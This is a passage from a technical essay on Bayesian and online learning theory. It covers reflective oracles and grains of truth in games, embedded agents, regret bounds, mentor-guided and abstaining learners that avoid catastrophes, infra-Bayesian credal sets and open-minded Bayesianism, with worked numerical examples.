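In a single round of matching pennies, two such players who know each other's programs must each choose heads with probability ½. If the matcher favoured heads, the mismatcher would strictly prefer tails, and then the matcher would strictly prefer tails too. The oracle's answers can be consistent only if both players are indifferent between heads and tails.

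This is also how the class avoids the conflict in Nachbar's theorem. A program can find out the probability that its opponent will show heads, but not the outcome of the opponent's random choice, so it can't always do the opposite. Some optimal strategies never randomise, but Leike and colleagues note that these are typically outside the class. Foster and Young's continuous payoffs are outside it too. Only countably many numbers are computable, so a payoff drawn from a continuous range is computable with probability zero.

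### What a computer can approximate

No computer can calculate the probabilities of a reflective oracle's answers to a known precision. If one could, a program could estimate, to within a third, the chance that the oracle would say yes when asked whether the program outputs 1. The program could then output 0 if the estimate was above ½ and 1 otherwise. Its output would be certain, so the oracle's answer would have to be certain too, but that answer would be wrong.

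Leike and colleagues prove, however, that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a computer can produce estimates that converge to its answers, although nobody can tell how close the current estimates are. At stage k, their procedure considers tables of answers to the first k questions, with all probabilities rounded to multiples of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the programs in question for k steps and rejects any table that contradicts what they do. It then tries to extend a surviving table to the next stage and backtracks if every extension fails. Each stage has finitely many tables, so the procedure can backtrack to it only finitely often, and the answers eventually settle.

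The class contains every computable strategy, and the optimal strategies for any computable game are also limit-computable. Leike and colleagues call their solution purely theoretical but think practical methods could follow from it. The search procedure itself is impractical, because there are already about 10³⁰ possible tables by stage 10, and even a learner that could search them all wouldn't know whether its current answers were right.

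### Players who don't know the game

In Kalai and Lehrer's model, players know their own payoffs. If Bayesian players also have to learn what game they are in, a grain of truth no longer guarantees that they approach an equilibrium.

Two learners can each give the true environment positive weight and play optimally given their beliefs, yet never exploit each other's predictable play. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies, using the dogmatic priors that can make AIXI follow an arbitrary policy. The matcher repeats heads, heads, tails, and the mismatcher always plays heads. The matcher wins two rounds in three but could win every round by always playing heads. The mismatcher could win every round by playing the opposite of the matcher's pattern. Neither tries, because each is nearly sure that any departure from its routine would mean zero reward forever.

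Players that use Thompson sampling do approach an equilibrium, because a Thompson sampler with a grain of truth is asymptotically optimal. Each player's environment consists of the game and the other players, and it has positive weight because the Thompson samplers are themselves programs in the class. For any ε > 0, the probability that a given player's policy is within ε of the best response to the others therefore tends to 1.

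This result covers any computable game, including games that never repeat and games in which players see only part of what happens. Like the theorem for a single Thompson sampler, it gives no convergence rate and doesn't guarantee that players avoid traps. The players also may never learn how the others would react in situations that don't arise. Leike and colleagues consider this unavoidable when the game is unknown.

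### A proof for Bayesian players, and its price

The 2016 paper also claimed that reflective oracles settle Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which Bayesian players repeat a game they know, but it gave no full proof. Leike and Taylor, with Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter, give one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. They distinguish two versions of the requirement. The weak version requires only that a player's beliefs satisfy absolute continuity and that its best response belong to the class, which is enough for a known repeated game. For unknown games, they use a strong version in which the true environment itself has positive prior weight.

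When the game is known, one can construct a single strategy, ζ, that belongs to the class and dominates every strategy in it, in the same sense that a mixture with a grain of truth dominates the true environment. A player who expects each opponent to follow ζ therefore has a grain of truth about whichever strategy in the class the opponent follows. The player's best response is also in the class, so all the players satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's conditions and eventually play almost as in a Nash equilibrium. They don't need to know that the others are Bayesian, which the 2016 paper wrongly treated as necessary.

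If the prior weights add up to 1, ζ can be the weighted average of all the strategies. With priors that favour short programs, the weights often add up to less than 1, which leaves some probability unassigned. The program for ζ then queries the oracle about its own probabilities to assign the rest.

The main drawback of this solution is that all the players must use the same reflective oracle. Many such oracles exist because the definition leaves some answers open, such as those about programs that never finish. A player with one oracle may have no hypothesis that matches an opponent who uses another. Levy reports that critics had attacked Kalai and Lehrer's assumption for requiring too much coordination. A shared oracle meets that requirement by coordinating the players from the start. Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that Nash equilibria arise naturally here only insofar as it is natural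 to give players a common oracle. The theorem also sets no limit on how long play takes to get close to an equilibrium.

### Agents that predict themselves

In the work described so far, a player has beliefs about the rest of the world and treats its own strategy as separate. Meulemans and colleagues drop this separation by using "universes" as hypotheses, each of which describes the agent's own actions together with everything else. A grain of truth then means that the agent gives positive weight to the true universe, which includes the agent itself. They again use reflective oracles to obtain this for a set of hypotheses that includes all computable universes.

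An agent that includes itself in its hypotheses can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. Suppose two copies of an agent play the prisoner's dilemma once, with the payoffs used above, and let s be the probability that the other copy makes the same choice. The expected payoff is 3s for cooperating and s + 4(1 − s) for defecting, so cooperating is better if s is above two thirds. Evidential decision theory recommends this calculation, because it favours the action that would be the best news about the world. Causal decision theory, the more orthodox view, counts only an action's effects. One copy's choice doesn't affect the other's, so causal decision theory recommends defecting whatever s is.

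The agents expect some similarity before seeing any evidence for it. Their prior favours universes with short descriptions, and a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents converge to a "subjective embedded equilibrium" if their beliefs contain a grain of truth. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is nearly a best response according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. This is a weaker conclusion than Kalai and Lehrer's. Two agents who always cooperate never see what would happen if one of them defected, so a false belief about it can last forever. A second concept, the embedded equilibrium, uses the true similarities between the agents, but the convergence result is for the subjective version. Anyone who prefers causal decision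 theory will also doubt that these agents are responding optimally.

These solutions all require a learner's hypotheses to include complete descriptions of opponents as complex as the learner itself. Vanessa Kosoy's incomplete models avoid this requirement by describing only some features of an environment.

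## What can replace the assumption?

Several weaker assumptions can replace a grain of truth, but the learner must still be right about something. Some require the truth to fit a description the learner already has. Others require a limit on how quickly risk changes from one situation to the next. The weakest assumption gives no protection against irreversible mistakes.

### Regret against a set of experts

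In online learning, an expert is any rule that recommends an action at each step. It can be a hypothesis, a policy or a fixed arm, and it doesn't have to be right. The learner only tries to do nearly as well as the best expert on its list.

Hedge, a standard algorithm for this, starts by giving N experts equal weight. At each step the learner follows an expert drawn at random in proportion to the weights. It then multiplies every expert's weight by e^(−η · loss), where η is a learning rate like the one in SafeBayes. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and η is well chosen, the learner's expected total loss over T steps exceeds the best expert's by at most

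√(T · ln N / 2).

With 1,024 experts and 10,000 steps, the bound is 186, or less than 0.02 per step. It holds for every sequence of losses, so it requires no assumptions about the process that generates them.

This would have helped the doctor who wrongly assumed that a drug's benefit is proportional to its dose and lost 0.7 per patient forever. The doctor could have treated each of the three doses as a separate expert. Each patient reveals the effect of only one dose, so this is a bandit problem. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives √(KT) as the order of the best possible regret for K arms and T rounds when an adversary sets the rewards. For three doses and 10,000 patients, that is about 173, up to a constant factor, compared with a loss of 7,000 under the wrong model.

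The guarantee doesn't cover irreversible mistakes, because it compares the learner with experts only in the situations the learner reached. In the earlier two-lever example, every expert would earn 0 after a wrong first pull, so the learner's regret stops growing even though it has lost all future reward. Plaut and colleagues add that a learner can make arbitrarily many harmful mistakes and still have average regret that goes to zero. With 1,024 experts and a million steps, Hedge's regret bound is 1,862, so if a loss of 1 is a death, the bound allows up to 1,862 more deaths than the best expert would have caused.

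Long-term plans are also a problem, because the learner has to follow a plan long enough to see its reward. If that takes 459 steps, a million steps allow about 2,180 trials, or two for each of 1,024 plans. A Bayesian learner with a grain of truth can do better, because every observation helps it find the right hypothesis, and it can then calculate a plan's value without trying it.

### Asking a mentor about unfamiliar inputs

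Plaut and colleagues set a stricter goal. In their model, the payoff of a step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened before, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on all T steps. Regret is the mentor's probability of doing so minus the learner's, and total regret must go to zero, not just the average per step. The learner never sees a payoff, because in reality one can see whether a catastrophe happens but not how likely it was. It learns only from queries, which show what the mentor would do with the current input.

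The model replaces the grain-of-truth assumption about the world with two other assumptions. The first, local generalization, is that copying the mentor's action from a similar input is nearly as safe as taking the mentor's action for the current one. The probability of avoiding catastrophe differs by at most L times the distance between the two inputs, for some constant L. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the learner knows and could learn if catastrophes were impossible.

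Local generalization alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the mentor's policy can be anything, a learner whose queries become rare will, in the worst case, almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even with a perfectly safe mentor. The proof uses two possible actions and inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. It divides this interval into equal sections and tosses a coin for each one to decide which action is safe there. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section, and its risk rises toward the middle, where it reaches L/2 divided by the number of sections. A query in one section therefore gives no information about any other.

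Suppose L is 1 and the learner makes 1,000 queries in a million steps. With 10,000 sections, at least 9,000 contain no query, and the learner can only guess there. It takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, at an average risk of one in 40,000, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout is about one in 77,000. But with 1,000 sections, the learner could query them all, and with a million, each mistake would carry so little risk that the learner would have at least a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

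This construction needs a mentor whose policy can switch back and forth without limit. The second assumption excludes such mentors by limiting the class in one of two ways:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension. This is the number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner when some policy in the class is always right.
- The class has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs on which its policies can produce every combination of two actions. The inputs must also be "smooth", meaning that no set of inputs is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as under a uniform distribution.

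Like the risk form of the grain of truth, smoothness is a lower bound with a constant factor. It requires the uniform distribution to give every set of inputs at least σ times its true probability. This restricts where inputs fall but not which of them are dangerous.

For two actions, the algorithm works as follows:

1. The learner replaces the class with a finite list of policies that approximates it, and gives them equal weight.
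2. At each step, it queries the mentor with a fixed probability p. After such a query, it uses Hedge to reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. If it makes no such query, it draws a policy according to the weights and notes the recommended action.
4. It looks through its record of unfamiliar inputs for one on which the mentor took that action. If none lies within a distance of ε^(1/n), where n is the number of features that describe an input, it queries the mentor and adds the answer to the record.
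5. Otherwise, it takes the recommended action.

Hedge limits the number of wrong actions to roughly εT, and the familiarity check limits the added risk of each one to L · ε^(1/n). With one feature and a million steps, Plaut and colleagues' choice of ε is 1/10,000. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the learner takes at most about 100 wrong actions, which each add at most L/10,000 to the risk, for a total of at most L/100. It queries the mentor on about 10% of steps.

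Both figures go to zero as T grows, but the rates depend heavily on the number of features. The table again leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Features (n) | Order of total regret | Share of steps with a query | Steps until these reach 1% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T^(−1/3) | T^(−1/6) | 10⁶ |
| 3 | T^(−1/7) | T^(−1/14) | 10¹⁴ |
| 10 | T^(−1/21) | T^(−1/42) | 10⁴² |

With ten features, the theorem therefore shows only that success is possible in principle.

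The learner doesn't need to know L, but a large L makes the guarantee weak. Suppose two patients differ only in a rare gene variant, and the distance between them is 0.1. The mentor gives the new drug to the patient without the variant, but copying that decision for the other patient would kill them with 90% probability. L must therefore be at least 9. Plaut and colleagues suggest that a detector for unusual inputs could supply the distances, but a detector that missed the variant would classify the patient who has it as familiar.

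An assumption of this kind is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's policy were certain to be catastrophic, the learner would have to avoid all mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee that, even with smooth inputs and a finite VC dimension.

Unlike the Bayesian agents that query a mentor, this approach doesn't depend on prior weights, and it can handle uncountably many policies. The learner also needs no model of what causes catastrophes. But the mentor's policy must still be in the class, so the realizability assumption now applies to the mentor instead of the world. This may be easier to satisfy, because the designers can choose the mentor. The learner is also only about as safe as the mentor. Because the model still compares the two on the same inputs, it doesn't count the harm from an action that leads to worse situations later. Liaw and Plaut cite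 a follow-up, *Safe learning under irreversible dynamics via asking for help*, among the works with formal guarantees for that case.

### Abstaining when no mentor is available

Liaw and Plaut drop the mentor and give the learner a safe default. At each step, the learner can abstain, which always gives a reward of 0, or commit, which means following an existing policy. The reward for committing is at most 1 but has no lower limit. For example, a car could stay parked or use a driving policy that its makers developed for ordinary conditions.

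The learner measures how unusual an input is by its distance from a fully familiar one, the origin. The expected reward of committing must be positive at the origin and may change by at most L per unit of distance. Inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. The learner sees a noisy reward when it commits and learns nothing when it abstains.

Two impossibility results show how cautious the learner has to be and when caution can't help. First, if the average distance of inputs from the origin is infinite, a learner that always commits on its first step can have infinite expected regret. Ordinary bandit algorithms that begin by trying every arm do this. Second, caution can't help if every input is very unusual. Suppose L is 1 and all inputs in a run of 1,000 steps are at distance 1,000. Committing might always earn 1 or always lose 999, and the learner can't find out which without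 trying. Trying once may lose 999 and never trying may forgo 1,000, so its worst-case regret grows in proportion to time either way.

Their algorithm therefore commits only inside a trusted region:

1. The learner abstains on inputs farther from the origin than about ln T.
2. It divides the rest into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)) and keeps an average of the rewards it has seen in each.
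3. It abstains permanently in a cube once the average is below zero by more than noise and variation within the cube could explain.
4. Everywhere else in the region, it commits.

The rule gives familiar inputs the benefit of the doubt. This is affordable because a commitment inside the region has an expected loss of at most about L · ln T, which is 14L for a million steps. The regret bound is of order

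(L + σ²) · T^((n+1)/(n+2)) · (ln T)^(n+1) + T · ν̄(ln T),

where σ measures the noise in the rewards and ν̄(ln T) is the probability that an input lies outside the region. The first term comes from learning which cubes are harmful, and the second from the rewards that the learner may forgo by abstaining on unfamiliar inputs.

For any fixed input distribution, both terms grow more slowly than T, so average regret goes to zero. The second term can still shrink very slowly as a share of T. If the probability of an input beyond distance r is 1/r, the learner abstains on about 7% of inputs in a run of a million steps and 3.6% in a run of a trillion. Ignoring constants, the first term exceeds T, the most the learner could forgo by always abstaining, until about 25 million steps with one feature and about 10³⁹⁰ steps with ten.

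The learner must know L, the noise level and T in advance. Underestimating L is dangerous because the learner would then misjudge how much it could lose inside the region. The region also grows with T, so the largest loss the learner accepts grows without limit. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that in their model any given error stops being catastrophic if T is large enough. A carmaker that can't accept even one fatal crash would therefore need to choose the region by the harm it can tolerate, and would lose the regret guarantee if that kept the region from growing.

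### Sets of distributions in place of exact hypotheses

In Kosoy's incomplete models, which later developed into infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis assigns every arm a credal set, a closed, convex set of probability distributions. The true distribution may be any member of the set and may change from step to step, even in response to what the learner does. The learner values an arm by its lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set.

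Kosoy illustrates the rule with an urn that contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. If the probability of red could be anything from 40% to 60%, a bet that pays $100 on red is worth $40, and so is the same bet on black. Either bet is worth $50 if the urn is known to contain 50 balls of each color. Many people also value the bets on the known urn more, but no single probability of red can explain this preference, because it would make the two bets on the unknown urn worth $100 together.

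A set can contain the truth even when no exact hypothesis matches it, as in this simplified version of another of Kosoy's examples. Every evening 1,000 people drive from a suburb to either the beach or the cinema, and the city has to set the traffic lights. An ordinary learner might list three hypotheses: that 20%, 50% or 80% of the drivers choose the beach. All three are false, because the split depends on the weather, the films and the lights. The hypothesis "1,000 people in total, split in any way" is true whatever the drivers do. The waiting times below are invented.

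| Setting of the lights | Wait per beach driver | Wait per cinema driver | Total wait in the worst case | Total wait if 90% go to the beach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the beach road | 1 minute | 4 minutes | 4,000 minutes | 1,300 minutes |
| Balanced | 2 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 2,500 minutes | 2,050 minutes |

The city chooses the balanced setting. If 90% of drivers always go to the beach, this adds 750 minutes of waiting every evening. The learner would never correct the mistake, because under its hypothesis it can't conclude that the pattern will continue.

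Regret in this framework doesn't count that loss, because it compares the learner's reward with the best worst-case reward it could have guaranteed had it known the right credal sets from the start. Here the best guarantee is a wait of 2,500 minutes, so the balanced setting has no regret. The learner still has to learn which hypothesis is right, for example whether the total is 1,000 or 2,000.

Kosoy proves that, for hypotheses with a suitable linear structure, regret over N steps grows like √N, up to logarithmic factors, or only logarithmically if there is a clear gap between the best arm and the others. These bounds allow infinitely many arms, and the reward may jump when the learner changes its choice slightly. For example, making a red light slightly longer may cause drivers to suddenly switch roads. Bounds against a set of experts usually need either a limited number of arms or rewards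 that vary with the arm in a regular way.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) develops a more general measure of difficulty for such hypotheses, the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient. The learner picks probabilities for its actions, and an adversary then picks a probability distribution over hypotheses whose average squared distance from the learner's current estimate is at most ε². The coefficient is the smallest expected shortfall that the learner can ensure against the worst such distribution. The adversary can include a hypothesis at squared distance 2ε², but can give it a probability of at most one half. The coefficient therefore also limits regret against hypotheses that the learner can already partly distinguish from its estimate.

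Infra-Bayesianism proper adds offsets to the credal sets. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) explains that the theory's basic object combines a probabilistic part with an offset, a number added to the expected reward. The offset can record what the learner would have earned if earlier observations had been different. Without this record, a learner that replans for the worst case after each observation may abandon the plan that was best at the outset.

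The true environment must still lie in one of the sets. If a festival sometimes brings out 3,000 drivers and every hypothesis has a fixed average total, the bounds don't apply. Larger sets make this failure less likely but weaken the guarantee. The set of all possible distributions always contains the truth, but under it each arm's value is that of its worst conceivable outcome, so there is no useful guarantee.

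The most natural statements about risk are inequalities, such as "this arm kills at most one patient in 1,000". Kosoy's main assumption rules out hypotheses of this form because simple examples of them often have poor regret bounds. Kosoy's algorithm, like others in its family, tries options that could still turn out to be the best. It plans for the worst within each hypothesis but is optimistic about which hypothesis is right, so it could try a deadly arm, which could be fatal.

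### Adding hypotheses during learning

Wenmackers and Romeijn's open-minded Bayesianism splits new theories off from a catch-all hypothesis. Each new theory gets its weight from the catch-all's prior probability. The true theory doesn't have to be on the list at the start, but somebody has to propose it eventually.

Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, asked whether the forecasts of a learner that can add new hypotheses converge to the true probabilities. They do if new hypotheses eventually stop arriving, because from then on the learner is an ordinary Bayesian with a grain of truth. If new hypotheses keep arriving, the forecasts can fail to converge under all of Wenmackers and Romeijn's versions of open-minded Bayesianism, even after the learner has added the truth to its list.

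The reason is overfitting. Suppose the learner is tossing a fair coin and already has the true hypothesis. After 20 tosses, somebody proposes a hypothesis under which those 20 results were certain and the next toss has a 90% chance of heads. The true hypothesis gave the 20 results a probability of about one in a million. Even if the new hypothesis gets a prior weight of only one in 10,000, it receives about 99% of the posterior, and the learner's next forecast is close to 90%. Later tosses will discredit this hypothesis, but somebody can then propose another that fits the longer record. The prior probability left for new hypotheses shrinks each time, but a perfect fit to a long enough record outweighs any small prior weight, so the learner's forecasts can go wrong infinitely often.

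Sterkenburg and de Heide propose giving new hypotheses no credit for fitting old data. Their "forward-looking" learner treats each new hypothesis as if it had predicted the past exactly as well as the learner itself did. The overfitted hypothesis would then start with a posterior weight of about one in 10,000, the same as its prior weight, and would gain weight only by predicting new tosses well.

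With this rule, the learner's actual forecasts contain a grain of truth once the true hypothesis joins the list. If it joins with a prior weight of 1%, the learner's total excess log loss from then on is at most ln 100, or 4.6 nats, however many false hypotheses arrive later. Sterkenburg and de Heide conclude that the learner's next-step forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one, under any fixed rule for choosing new hypotheses and their weights from the data. They conjecture, but have not proved, that the learner's forecasts for the whole future also converge.

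Ignoring old evidence can be dangerous when that evidence consists of disasters. Suppose three patients with the rare gene variant have died, and a doctor proposes that the drug kills 90% of such patients. The clinic gives this hypothesis a weight of 1%, and all its other hypotheses put the risk at one in 1,000. The three deaths led to the proposal, so they don't count in its favour. The clinic therefore puts the next such patient's risk at about 1%, although it is really 90%. If that patient dies too, the weight of the doctor's hypothesis rises to about 90%. The clinic could avoid the fourth death by giving the proposal a larger weight at the start, but that would use up more of its reserve, and a proposal that only seemed to explain the deaths could get the same large weight.
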